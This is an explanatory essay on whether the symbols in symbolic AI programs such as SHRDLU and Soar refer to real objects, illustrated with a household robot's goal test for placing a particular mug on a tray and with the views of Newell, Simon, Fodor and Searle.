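# Whether the symbols in symbolic AI systems refer to real objects, and what follows for specifying goals

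## What it means for a program's symbol to refer to an object

A symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) program stores information as discrete symbols, such as words, numbers and logical expressions, and solves problems by following explicit rules for combining and rewriting them. The other main approach to AI trains artificial neural networks on data. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) treats SHRDLU as the standard example of a symbolic system. Terry Winograd developed SHRDLU at MIT in 1968. It carried out English commands such as "Pick up a big red block" by moving blocks around in a small virtual world. Programs written in the Soar architecture are also symbolic systems.

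In SHRDLU, it was fairly clear what a symbol stood for, because Winograd had supplied both the symbols and the blocks. A robot in a kitchen is different because its programmers didn't create the objects around it. If its memory holds a symbol that people read as "Ann's mug", one can ask whether the symbol refers to that mug, and whether it would still do so if nobody read it that way. The answer matters to anyone who gives the robot a goal, because they have a particular mug in mind while the program works on a symbol.

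### From a spoken instruction to a mug

Suppose a household robot runs a symbolic program. Ben, who shares a house with Ann, tells the robot, "Put Ann's mug on the tray." Ann's mug is blue and stands on the counter next to Ben's, which came from the same set. The program turns the sentence into a formal goal, on(M7, T1), where M7 is its internal name for the mug and T1 its name for the tray.

Several steps must go right for Ben's words to lead to the mug. His sentence must be translated into the formal goal, where the token M7 replaces the phrase "Ann's mug". M7 is an entry in memory, and the program stores a few facts with it, such as that the object is a mug, that it is blue, and where it was last located. Those facts connect M7 with sensor data, here a patch of blue pixels in the camera image and, later, a pressure reading from the gripper. The sensor data come from some physical object,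 which is Ann's mug if all has gone well. Ben gets what he wanted only if that object is the one he was thinking of when he spoke.

Present-day robots go wrong along this chain. *EgoAsk* (2026), which presents a way of teaching household robots through smart glasses, opens with an imagined breakfast at which the robot serves coffee in the wrong mug because it has no information about which mug belongs to the user. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that robots that take commands in words may also reach for the wrong object when there are several of the same kind. Its method calls for a command that singles out one object, such as "mushroom on the left", but the paper cautions that too specific a command can fall outside what the robot has learned to follow. These mistakes show that identifying the object a phrase refers to among several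 similar ones is still an engineering problem, though they are not evidence about symbols as such, because these robots run on neural networks.

### Tokens, structures and referents

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, set out its basic terms in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern, a token as one instance of that pattern, and a symbol structure as several tokens in some physical relation, such as being next to one another. On a street map, each small cross printed for a church is a token of the same symbol, and a cross beside a blue line is a symbol structure that represents a church by a river. In the robot's memory, M7 may occur in on(M7, T1) and again in colour(M7, blue). Strictly speaking, these are two tokens, though both can be called "the token M7" when the difference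 doesn't matter.

The shape of a token is arbitrary. Harnad (2003), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, points out that the numeral "2" looks nothing like two-ness, and that the rules of arithmetic operate on the shapes of numerals, not their meanings. The robot's program also operates on the shapes of its symbols, so if a programmer replaced every M7 with X12, the robot would make exactly the same movements. Nothing about the characters connects them to Ann's mug, so any connection must come from something else.

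A token's referent is the thing in the world that it stands for. The referent of a cross on the map, for example, is a particular church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes reference as a relation between representational tokens, which can be words, concepts, mental maps or pictures, and objects or properties. A token can also lack a referent. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of "Zeus", a name that purports to be about someone but fails to be. M7 would also lack a referent if the vision software had mistaken a reflection in the oven door for a mug and created an entry for it.

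A referent is also different from a meaning. When Harnad wrote, "Tony Blair" and "the UK's current prime minister" had the same referent but different meanings. He considers the suggestion that a word's meaning is the means of picking out its referent. In the kitchen, "Ann's mug" and "the mug nearest the sink" may pick out the same object this morning. By the afternoon they may pick out different objects, and it will then matter which description the program stored with M7.

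Ben's intended referent is the mug he would point to if the robot asked "Which mug do you mean?" In a similar example from the Stanford entry, a speaker who knows two people called Boris, a friend and a former prime minister, remarks that Boris likes to party. If a listener asks "Which Boris do you mean?", the speaker's answer seems to settle whom the remark was about. The intended referent depends on what Ben had in mind, whereas the referent of M7 depends on whatever connects M7 to the world, so the two can differ. Even before the robot is involved, Ben may describe the wrong mug. If he has mixed up the two blue mugs, his words describe Ann's while he is thinking of his own.

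### Derived and intrinsic reference

Maps show how reference can depend on people. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) describes a slab whose markings match, by coincidence, the layout of a town called Twin Peaks. The slab represents nothing on its own. If someone makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend visiting the town, the markings become a map of the town, but only because someone uses them that way. This kind of reference is derived, whereas a token has intrinsic reference if it would refer without any outside interpreter.

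A thermometer is a harder case. Its column rises as the room warms whether or not anyone reads it, so its link to the temperature is real and doesn't depend on a reader, but people built the thermometer and painted the scale on it. Speaks discusses a similar case, a car's fuel gauge, whose needle is about the petrol in the tank. He notes that philosophers who reserve original (that is, underived) aboutness for minds must explain the gauge's aboutness through people's minds. One of the main disputes in this area is whether a reliable causal link could be enough for intrinsic reference. The dispute applies to M7 because a camera and a gripper link it to objects much as expanding liquid links the column to the room.

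The least contested example of intrinsic reference is a thought. When Ann thinks of her mug, her thought is about the mug without anyone having to interpret it. Harnad asks whether a word inside a running computer is like a word in a head or like a word on a page, which depends on readers for its reference. He groups the numerals in a desk calculator with words on a page. Even the example of thought is disputed. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) reads the philosopher Daniel Dennett as holding that humans, too, have only derived intentionality, and argues that he fails to establish this for thoughts. If Dennett were right, M7 and Ann's thought would differ only in degree or in history, and the robot's reliance on something outside it for its symbols' reference would no longer count against it. One would still have to find out which mug M7 referred to.

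### Three questions about M7

Discussions of whether a machine's symbols "really mean anything" tend to mix up these questions:

1. Does M7 refer to anything at all, and if so, is that reference intrinsic or derived?
2. Which thing does it refer to?
3. Does the goal test pass only when the thing that Ben meant is where Ben wanted it?

A goal test is the check a program uses to determine whether its goal has been achieved. Newell and Simon say that to state a problem is to designate a test for a class of symbol structures and a generator of candidate structures; the problem is solved when the generator produces a structure that passes the test. In a robot built this way, the test searches the symbol structures in memory for on(M7, T1). The mug and the tray affect the result only through what the sensors and the program's rules have written into memory.

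When everything works as intended, M7 refers to Ann's mug, the mug is on the tray, and the test passes because the mug is there. People probably fail to distinguish the questions because their answers agree in cases like this. Small changes to the story are enough to make the answers differ.

Suppose the robot's installer typed in one line, "M7, mug, blue, left-hand hook, Ann's", and the program holds nothing else about the mug. M7 then seems to refer to the mug only because the installer decided what the line stood for. When Ben gives his command, the robot drives to the left-hand hook, grips the blue object hanging there, which is Ann's mug, and sets it on the tray. So a robot can succeed completely even if its symbols have only derived reference. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, is a similar case. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) describes how Shakey perceived its surroundings,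 built a world model (an internal description of them), parsed sentences, and made and carried out plans, while its programmers had specified by hand what its symbols stood for. One can object that Shakey's sensors also tied some of its symbols to the world, so Nunes and Antunes are wrong to credit all of the symbols' meaning to the programmers. Shakey's successes can't settle this, because it would have moved the same way on either account.

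The test can be unreliable even when M7 refers to the right object throughout. Suppose the robot's cameras recorded Ann unwrapping the mug, and the program has tracked it without a gap ever since. The robot sets the mug on the very rim of the tray and opens the gripper. One of the program's rules adds on(M7, T1) to memory whenever the gripper releases the mug above the tray, so the test passes. A second later, the mug tips over and breaks on the floor.

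In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith describes a programmer who specifies that a program, given a number C, should produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The numeral "14" referred to 14, but the specification left out part of what the programmer wanted.

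In a third variation, M7 is attached to Ben's mug because the camera software confused the two mugs earlier. The robot puts Ben's mug on the tray and the test passes. In one respect it passes correctly, since the object M7 refers to is on the object T1 refers to. But Ann's mug is still on the counter, so Ben's goal has not been met even though the formal goal has.

It can also be unclear whether a symbol refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. Smith recounts that on October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. If the station's computers held a symbol for those missiles, it could have lacked a referent, as "Zeus" does, because there were no missiles. It could also have referred to the moon, the object reflecting the signals,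 and misdescribed it. A case can be made for either answer, and the alarm was false either way.

Reference matters as well as the goal test. Nobody can score the robot's performance without first settling which mug counts, and that depends on which mug Ben referred to. M7's own reference matters for predicting what the robot will do when things change. Ben can't predict from a record of correct fetches alone what will happen after Ann moves her mug to another shelf or he buys a third blue one. He also needs to know what connects M7 to the mug and whether that connection would survive the change.

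### Reference, understanding and consciousness

None of this requires the robot to understand anything. In the best-known argument about machine understanding, the Chinese Room (1980), John Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers satisfy Chinese readers outside, but the characters mean nothing to him. He concludes that a computer running the same program would understand nothing either. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the question of understanding from Harnad's problem of how a system's internal symbols can be meaningful, whether or not the system understands. They argue that some language models can have internal states that are connected to the world in the right way, but that such states are probably not enough for understanding.

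Harnad also distinguishes reference from consciousness. He thinks a robot's symbols would be grounded if it could detect, identify and act on the things they stand for, but that the robot might still have no experience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that a model trained only to predict text can develop internal representations that track parts of the world, but denies that this settles whether the model has knowledge or understanding in the human sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

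Everyday cases also suggest that reference and understanding are separate. The barcode on a parcel refers to that parcel through the courier's records, although the barcode understands nothing. Ben understands his own sentence, but if Ann threw her mug away this morning, there is no longer a mug in the house for him to refer to.

The separation is less clear on Franz Brentano's view. He held in 1874 that being directed at an object is the mark of the mental and that nothing physical has this property. Maps and gauges look like counterexamples, so his defenders restrict the claim to original aboutness. If they are right, a robot whose M7 had intrinsic reference would have a mind. Speaks calls the restricted claim a substantive thesis, one that needs an argument and does not follow from the meaning of "about". The claim does not apply to derived reference, which a printed cross on a street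 map already has.

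## How a Soar program represents objects and detects success

In a Soar program, one can state exactly what M7 is and what the goal test does with it. Newell helped design Soar, which dates from the early 1980s. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes it as a fixed set of building blocks for AI programs, consisting of memories, a decision procedure and several learning mechanisms. He counts over twenty real-world robots among its applications. Development continues, and the Soar project's website lists a 45th workshop and pages on the Robot Operating System, a common software layer for connecting a robot's sensors and motors.

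A Soar program is a set of if-then rules that a programmer adds to Soar for a particular task. Soar itself contains no knowledge of mugs or trays, and it can't solve any problem without such rules.

### The mug in working memory

Working memory holds the program's description of the current situation. It consists of triples, each with an identifier, an attribute and a value. The kitchen might look like this, with a caret in front of each attribute:

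```
(S1 ^type state ^thing M7 ^thing K1 ^thing T1 ^thing H1 ^ontop O1)
(M7 ^type mug ^colour blue ^owner Ann)
(K1 ^type counter)
(T1 ^type tray)
(H1 ^type shelf)
(O1 ^top M7 ^bottom K1)
```

Each line collects the triples that share an identifier. The mug's colour takes one triple, (M7 ^colour blue). Its location takes three. One links the current state, S1, to a relation, O1, and the other two identify M7 as the top of O1 and the counter, K1, as the bottom. The notation on(M7, K1) is shorthand for those three triples.

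The same memory forms a graph in which identifiers are nodes, attributes are labelled arrows, and words such as "blue" are end points. Soar deletes any node that can't be reached from a state by following the arrows. If a faulty rule removed the arrows leading to M7, Soar would delete M7 from memory even though the mug was still on the counter.

Soar generates the identifiers as it runs, each a capital letter followed by digits, so the same mug might become M12 after a restart. According to the Soar Manual's *The Soar Architecture*, the attributes and values define an entry, and the identifier is only a label for it. The programmer chooses words such as "mug" and "Ann", which stay the same from run to run but also have no meaning for the architecture. In the manual's example, a program about blocks would run just as well if its author had consistently called them chandeliers. The manual also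 states that entries in working memory have no predefined relationship to real objects. This leaves open whether a program's sensors and behaviour could establish one.

A programmer can't write a rule containing M7, because nobody knows before the program runs which identifier the mug will get. The Soar Manual's *The Syntax of Soar Programs* explains that rules must use variables in place of identifiers. So the programmer can't define success with a rule that stops the program when M7 is on T1. The programmer must either describe the mug in the rule or arrange for M7 to appear in a goal stored in working memory, where a rule can compare it with the current situation.

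### A test and a generator

Such a comparison can serve as the test in Newell and Simon's definition of a problem, which pairs a test with a generator of candidates. They offered the definition as an answer to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how people can look for something they don't know, and how they would recognise it if they found it. On Newell and Simon's account, one can have a test without a solution. Chess players can easily check for checkmate, but no known generator produces only winning moves. Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. The test accepts any expression X = E for which AE + B = CE + D. A poor generator would try one number after another. A better one subtracts CX and B from both sides and divides by A − C, which gives X = (D − B)/(A − C).

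The equation fits the definition of a problem unusually well because the person who set it wants an expression and gets one. Ben, however, wants a mug on a tray, so a structure that passes the test is useful to him only if it corresponds to the mug's actual position. The definition doesn't require that correspondence. Newell and Simon said that a symbol system exists in a world of objects beyond its own symbols, but they dealt separately with the connection between symbols and objects, which they called designation.

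In Soar, the generator is a set of operators, each of which changes the current state into a new one. The test can either specify one desired state or be a procedure that recognizes any of several. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, used the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame, as an example of a goal with one desired arrangement. They suggested a test procedure for checkmate, which many positions satisfy. The same paper listed interaction with an external environment among the major features Soar still lacked. Soar's designers therefore worked out how to represent goals on tasks in which a program could change only its own data.

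For Ben's command, the program can store the desired arrangement in working memory:

```
(S1 ^desired D1)
(D1 ^top M7 ^bottom T1)
```

A rule then carries out the goal test:

```
sp {mug*detect*goal
   (state <st> ^desired <d> ^ontop <r>)
   (<d> ^top <m> ^bottom <t>)
   (<r> ^top <m> ^bottom <t>)
-->
   (<st> ^success yes)}
```

The lines above the arrow are conditions, and the line below it is the action. Names in angle brackets are variables, and a variable must match the same symbol everywhere it occurs. The rule therefore matches only if some relation in the current state has the same top and bottom as D1. At the start it doesn't match, because D1 pairs M7 with the tray while O1 pairs M7 with the counter. A second rule, not shown here, halts the program when the main state has the success mark.

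*Blocksworld Soar Rules* (Laird, 1995) takes the other approach in a small example program that still accompanies the manual. The program has three blocks and a table, and a single rule checks whether block A is on B, B is on C and C is on the table. If so, it prints a message and halts. The rule finds the blocks by their names, and working memory contains no separate description of the goal. A mug rule written this way would look for anything with type "mug" and owner "Ann" on anything with type "tray". If Ann has two mugs, this version passes for either of them, while the version with D1 passes only for the entry that D1 contains. The result of the D1 version therefore depends on which identifier the program put into D1 when it translated Ben's sentence.

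### One decision cycle

Soar repeats a cycle of five phases until a rule halts it or the user interrupts it. In the input phase, functions connected to the sensors add new data to working memory and remove outdated data.

In the proposal phase, every rule whose conditions match fires, until no new rule matches. Some rules draw conclusions from the data. In one of Laird's examples, a rule marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than eight inches away, so that other rules can test for the mark instead of the distance. Other rules propose operators. The blocks program has a rule that proposes moving any clear block onto any other clear thing, and a similar rule here would propose moving the mug to the tray and moving it to the shelf. Further rules may state preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject one outright.

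In the decision phase, a fixed procedure uses these preferences to select a single operator. In the application phase, rules that match the selected operator make its changes to working memory. The output phase sends any commands to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

In Soar, a conclusion lasts only while its conditions hold. If a rule marks the tray as clear because nothing is on it, the mark disappears as soon as something is on it. The changes an operator makes, by contrast, stay in memory until another operator removes them or the state they belong to disappears. The success mark is a conclusion, so it lasts exactly as long as the relation that produced it.

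### When the preferences don't settle the choice

If no preference favours either the tray or the shelf, the decision procedure can't choose, and Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, S2, in which the program can work on the choice without disturbing the first state. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when the program has selected one but lacks the rules to carry it out.

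The program can use S2 for look-ahead. It copies the goal and the current arrangement into S2 and applies the first operator there. This produces a relation with M7 at the top and T1 at the bottom. Because the goal rule's first condition accepts any state, the rule matches in S2 and marks S2 as successful. Another rule turns that mark into a preference for the tray. This resolves the impasse, and Soar deletes S2 and the imagined arrangement but keeps the preference. Soar can also store the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that the same choice needs no look-ahead next time.

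The mug has been on the counter throughout. If the goal rule had halted the program directly, as the rule in Laird's blocks program does, the program would have stopped at this point, having succeeded only in a substate. The mug program therefore uses a second rule, which checks only the main state, to halt.

### The first run: changing memory alone

Suppose that the programmer has written the operator as one would for a puzzle. Once Soar has selected it, two rules fire together, as in Laird's program. One removes the old relation O1 and the other adds a new one:

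```
(S1 ^ontop O2)
(O2 ^top M7 ^bottom T1)
```

The goal rule matches, the success mark appears and the program halts. All this happens in the application phase, before the phase in which the program could have sent a command to the arm.

The blocks program's first rule creates blocks A, B and C and the table as entries in working memory. They exist only as those entries, so moving a block means changing the entries, and the program's record of where block A is can't be wrong. Applying the same kind of operator to Ann's mug produces, at best, a prediction of what would happen if the robot moved the mug.

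### The second run: moving the mug

For the second run, the programmer removes the two rules that rewrite the relation and adds one that sends a motor command. Soar's working memory has an input link, where sensor data arrive, and an output link, where rules place commands. The Soar Manual illustrates both with a system that uses a camera and a robotic arm to move real blocks. A separate vision program works out the blocks' coordinates, and an input function writes them on the input link. An output function translates commands on the output link for the program that controls the arm.

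If the tray is at horizontal position 4 and height 0, the command for the mug might read:

```
(I3 ^place M7 ^x-destination 4 ^y-destination 1)
```

I3 is the output link. The arm needs a position at which to close its gripper, and the label M7 doesn't provide one. The output function can look up the position stored with M7 and send it to the arm, which will then grip whatever is there.

The command doesn't change the relation O1, so the goal rule still doesn't match. The operator stays selected over the next cycles with nothing more to do, which Soar also treats as an impasse. Laird notes that the program then usually waits for the action to finish. He says real-time behaviour needs a cycle time of around 50 milliseconds. At that rate, a three-second movement takes about sixty cycles, each of which begins by reading the sensors again.

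When the mug reaches the tray, the vision program reports its new position and the input function replaces the old coordinates. A rule then has to turn those coordinates into a relation. The manual gives a simplified rule for blocks, which marks one block as above another if both have the same horizontal position and the first is higher. A similar rule would now add the relation O2, recording that M7 is on T1 in the same form as in the first run. The goal rule, which has not been changed, then matches and the program halts.

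This second run depends on details that didn't matter in the first. A mug hanging in the gripper over the tray would satisfy the manual's simplified rule, so a rule for "on" needs another condition, perhaps that the gripper is empty. The program also needs a way to tell that the new coordinates belong to M7 and not to Ben's mug. The manual's rule avoids this problem by creating new entries for the blocks the camera reports, but that would not help here because the goal contains M7.

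### What the goal rule can't distinguish

In the first run, an operator added O2 to memory, and it stays there until another operator removes it, even if Ann takes the mug away. In the second run, rules derive O2 from the sensor data, so if Ann lifts the mug off the tray and the camera registers this, O2 is removed and so is the success mark. This is an advantage of the second program, but it comes from the rules that maintain O2. The goal rule doesn't test where the relation came from, so it would also match if a simulator supplied the data. The Soar Manual mentions a simulator as another way to implement the blocks task.

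A programmer could write a stricter test that reads the coordinates directly from the input link. Imagined arrangements couldn't pass it, because substates have no perceptual input of their own and can get it only through the main state. But look-ahead would then need a second test, and the programmer would have to make sure that both tests described the same goal. The input link is also part of working memory, and a simulator or an old camera recording could fill it just as well, so the robot would still depend on whatever writes to the link.

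Many robot programs will fall somewhere between the two runs. According to the manual, a program may send a motor command and also keep an internal model of the expected result, in which case the operator has to update the model. If the goal rule reads that model, it can match while the arm is still moving. The mug that tipped off the rim of the tray could count as delivered in this way.

### The spatial-visual system

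Rules over coordinates become clumsy when objects have complicated shapes, so Soar now includes a spatial-visual system between perception and working memory. Laird writes that in real environments many symbol structures must be grounded in the perception of objects, and he assigns this work to this system. For robots, it maintains a scene graph, which is a three-dimensional model of the objects around the robot and their positions.

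To find out whether the mug is on the tray, a program issues a command that sets up a filter, which computes the relation from the geometry and places the result in working memory. Other filters compute properties of single objects, such as colour, shape or height. With the right filter, the programmer no longer has to write a rule that turns coordinates into "on".

According to the Soar Manual's *Spatial Visual System*, a program can also change internal copies of the scene and extract relations from those. This makes look-ahead more reliable. If the program moves a tray with a mug on it in the copy, it can extract the new relations from the new geometry, so the programmer needn't list everything that a movement changes or leaves alone. But the filter can now produce "on" from an imagined scene as well as from the current one. A result from the imagined scene is only a prediction until the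 arm has moved, although better geometry makes it more accurate.

The system also relies on other software to find the objects. Joseph, who had reimplemented the system, explained on a Soar forum that it doesn't recognise objects and expects geometric information, such as positions and simplified outlines, instead of images (Joseph and Sudia, 2013, *Status of computer vision in SOAR*). Laird (2022) adds that Soar has no built-in ability to learn perceptual categories. In the kitchen, some other program must have separated the blue mug from the counter behind it and classified it as a mug before M7 could receive any of this information.

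Once an object is in the scene, the program can keep its entry even when the camera can't see it. Laird describes a tabletop robot whose arm moves in front of a red object and almost completely hides it. The program uses its knowledge of three-dimensional space and object persistence to keep a symbol for the object in working memory. The kitchen robot would need the same ability, since its gripper may hide the mug just as the robot sets it down. The filter for "on" may then be using an inferred position, and if the mug has slipped, the program won't detect this until the gripper moves away.

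## Whether the symbols designate anything outside the program

The same rule found the same pattern in memory in both runs of the mug program, but something happened to the mug only in the second. People who think M7 can refer to Ann's mug would point to the camera and the arm in that run, while those who doubt it would point out that the rule worked identically in both.

### Designation as access to an object

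Newell and Simon defined an expression as designating an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on it. In both cases, they wrote, the system has gained access to the object through the expression. If the robot can use M7 to find Ann's mug and lift it, M7 designates the mug. The definition doesn't mention understanding or anyone who interprets the expression.

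Newell and Simon took the idea of designation from how symbols work inside a computer. In their account, formal logic had treated symbols as meaningless tokens, and the early theory of computation had treated data as inert strings of zeroes and ones. This changed in 1956 with list processing, a programming technique they had helped to invent. A list in memory could hold the address of another list, which a program could use to reach it. Colleagues kept asking where the actual data were, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures.

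A memory address is an easy case of designation, because the hardware always retrieves the contents stored at that address. The symbol M7 designates something in this way whether or not the robot has a camera, because Soar's rules can use it to find the triples that give the mug's type, colour and owner. But no hardware guarantees that those triples refer to a mug in the kitchen.

In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell defined designation relative to a process. Roughly, a symbol designates an object relative to a process if, when the process takes the symbol as input, its behavior depends on the object. Anderson and Perlis (2002), in *Symbol Systems*, note that this ties a symbol to its use in a particular machine and lets almost anything be a symbol. M7 can designate an entry in memory relative to the routine that matches rules, and perhaps a mug relative to the routine that drives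 the arm. Newell treated it as a hypothesis that symbols in his sense include the ones people use every day. So one can accept that M7 designates the mug and still ask whether it refers to the mug as Ben's words do.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, gave a fuller account of how symbols connect to the world. They were answering researchers who held that people and robots deal with their surroundings directly, with little or no use of internal symbols. In Vera and Simon's account, perceptual processes turn sensory stimuli into symbols, and motor processes turn other symbols into movements. Together these processes give the symbols their semantics, which Vera and Simon equate with operational definitions. In their example, certain patterns of stimulation create the symbol CAT in memory, and CAT designates the animal, not the English word. A motor symbol may designate petting, with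 parameters that direct it at the cat. CAT also gives the system access to its stored information about cats, much as an index entry leads to an encyclopedia article.

They add that having CAT in memory doesn't guarantee that a cat is there, because the perceptual processes may have encoded the stimulus incorrectly. They also allow that the connection can be very indirect, as it is for "China", and refer readers to philosophers for a full theory of denotation.

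### Whether the battery counts

Taken literally, Newell and Simon's definition implies that M7 in a robot's memory designates the robot's battery and its programmer. The robot's behaviour depends on both, because the arm stops when the charge runs out and the programmer could have written different rules.

Their phrase about access through the expression suggests a way to exclude the battery, which the robot depends on whatever is in its memory. If a rule deleted M7, the arm would need as much current as before, but the robot could no longer fetch the mug. Newell's later version makes the comparison easier to state. The arm routine moves the arm to the mug when its input is M7 and to the shelf when its input is H1. It needs the battery in both cases, so the battery can't be what M7 in particular designates. The same reasoning excludes the programmer, with one exception. If she typed in the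 mug's position by hand, the arm's destination does depend on her, through M7.

Even with this amendment, the definition is broad. The arm's response to M7 also depends on the camera lens and on the counter, since moving the counter would move the mug. These are also links in the chain between the mug and the token, and the definition doesn't single out the mug as what M7 stands for.

It is also unclear which internal states should count as symbols. Anderson and Perlis discuss Genghis, a six-legged walking robot built by Rodney Brooks. Two numbers represent the position of each leg, one horizontal and one vertical. A simple mechanism keeps adding up the six horizontal values and sends the sum to every leg, so that when one leg is forward, all the legs move back slightly to compensate. The numbers depend on the legs and also affect them, so the 1976 definition fits. Anderson and Perlis think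 calling them symbols would stretch the word, and they prefer to say that the numbers are causally coupled to the legs, as the arms of a Watt governor are coupled to the speed of an engine. One reason they give is that such states don't combine into larger structures, as M7 and T1 do in a goal. That is a good reason to deny that the numbers work like words, but less obviously a reason to deny that they represent the legs. Anderson and Perlis themselves accept that Genghis contains representation of some kind.

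### The symbol CAT when there is no cat

The definition has more trouble with mistakes than with batteries. Suppose a fox walks past and CAT appears in memory. Vera and Simon would say that the system has encoded the stimulus wrongly. But the system's behaviour now depends on the fox, and if it pets anything, it will pet the fox. On the 1976 definition, CAT then seems to designate the fox, in which case the system has made no mistake. The same problem arises if the coordinates stored with M7 lead the kitchen robot's arm to Ben's mug. The robot then affects Ben's mug through M7, so M7 designates Ben's mug for the moment.

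Vera and Simon can call this an error only if CAT still designates cats when a fox produces it. They could say that the perceptual process normally responds to cats, but then they would have to say which occasions are normal. They could also say that somebody designed the process to respond to cats, but then the designer's intentions help to fix what CAT designates, and its reference is partly derived. The concession about CAT doesn't refute their account, since any theory of reference has to allow for mistakes, but it does mean that designation depends on more than a symbol's present causes and effects. This matters for Ben because if M7 designated whatever the gripper closed on, every mug delivered would be the right one.

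### The formality condition

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the mind is a kind of computer that contains representations, but he argued that reference plays no part in how such a system operates. He made this argument in his 1980 paper *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, which John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design* (1981). According to the paper's formality condition, a computation applies to symbols because of their form, roughly their shape, and one can specify the computation without mentioning truth, reference or meaning.

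Fodor imagines two lakes called Lake Erie and two people who each think "Lake Erie is wet", one about each lake. Similarly, suppose robots in two houses run the same program and, by coincidence, have the same contents in memory, including the label M7 for the mug. In one house the mug is Ann's, and in the other it belongs to a stranger. The goal rule compares the M7 in the stored goal with the M7 in the current arrangement. It does the same thing in both houses because the symbols are the same, even though the mugs are different.

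A mug can still affect the computation. If somebody moves it, the camera supplies new coordinates, which the rules then use. But the mug acts only through the input, so anything else that produced the same input would have the same effect. Fodor makes this point with a computer whose senses are "oracles" that write on its memory tape. The computation would run the same way whether the oracles reported the surroundings accurately or a demon typed the same entries to deceive the machine.

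He supports the condition by comparing two instructions, "If it's the case that P, do such and such" and "If you believe it's the case that P, do such and such". They differ, because someone who falsely believes P complies with the second by acting and with the first by not acting. But anyone trying to follow either instruction has to go about it in the same way, because doing all you can to find out whether P is true is also doing all you can to find out whether to believe it. So, like the advice to buy low and sell high, an instruction to act if P is true, whether or not you believe it, gives you little help in deciding what to do.

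The programmer of the mug robot is in this position. She can write a rule that stops the program when memory contains on(M7, T1), and she can improve the sensors and rules that put it there. But she can't write a rule that stops the program when the mug is on the tray, regardless of what memory contains.

M7 could still have a referent. Fodor said explicitly that a system's representations can have semantic properties that its operations can't access. He applied the formality condition to human thought as well, and he took it for granted that people's thoughts refer to things. For the robot, it follows only that its program can't check the entry against M7's referent. Similarly, the barcode on a parcel affects the scanner only through its stripes but still refers to that particular parcel.

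### SHRDLU's missing blocks

Fodor did deny that certain machines refer to anything, and he needed more than the formality condition to do so. He considered SHRDLU, calling it a mere computer "which dreams that it's a robot". He pointed out that its blocks didn't exist. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory to hold the data it would have held if there had been blocks. Fodor concluded that all the machine's beliefs were false and that this made no difference to it.

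Fodor's second example is a machine that answers baseball questions. Someone types a question about National League pitchers, and the machine types "Robin Roberts, who won 28." Fodor says a programmer may interpret this as a statement about Roberts, but the machine has no access to that interpretation and hasn't referred to Roberts.

The two verdicts are hard to reconcile. A statement can be false only if it is about something, or at least purports to be, so if SHRDLU's symbols were meaningless, its beliefs would be neither true nor false. By calling them false, Fodor treats them as claims about physical blocks. They could instead be read as claims about the virtual blocks, the data structures that the program changes when it carries out a command. On this reading, most of the beliefs are true. SHRDLU can affect those structures and its answers depend on them, which is all that Newell and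 Simon require for designation. The computation is the same on both readings, so it can't settle which is right.

Fodor believes his own thought that Roberts won 28 games is about Roberts because of how the two of them are causally situated in the world. He doesn't say exactly what this relation is, and he doubts that psychology will ever describe it. A general theory of it would need laws connecting thinkers with everything they can think about, and those laws would have to describe each object in scientific terms. A theory covering thoughts about salt would have to wait until chemists identified salt as NaCl, and scientific descriptions of some other objects may never be found.

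Fodor's pessimism is about a general theory, though, and an engineer doesn't need one to find out whether a particular camera is following a particular mug. In the second run, M7 is causally related to the mug. SHRDLU is therefore a poor model for the kitchen robot, and Fodor's paper doesn't rule out that the robot's symbols refer.

### Searle inside the robot

Searle denies that the symbols refer to anything outside the program, at least in the way thoughts do. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) aimed the Chinese Room argument mainly at a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a reader will say no, although this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's machines could give similar answers.

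Searle imagines himself in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which stand for this program's background knowledge, story and questions. He matches the characters by their shapes. When he does the same task in English, he knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese he knows only which squiggle follows which. He thought the argument applied equally to SHRDLU.

A natural objection is that the room has no contact with any hamburgers. Searle reports a reply along these lines from Yale, that a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs would have genuine understanding. He first observes that this concedes part of his case, because it adds causal relations with the world to the manipulation of symbols. Then he modifies the experiment slightly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, by imagining himself inside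 the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. He concludes that he understands nothing new and that the robot has no intentional states, meaning states that are about something.

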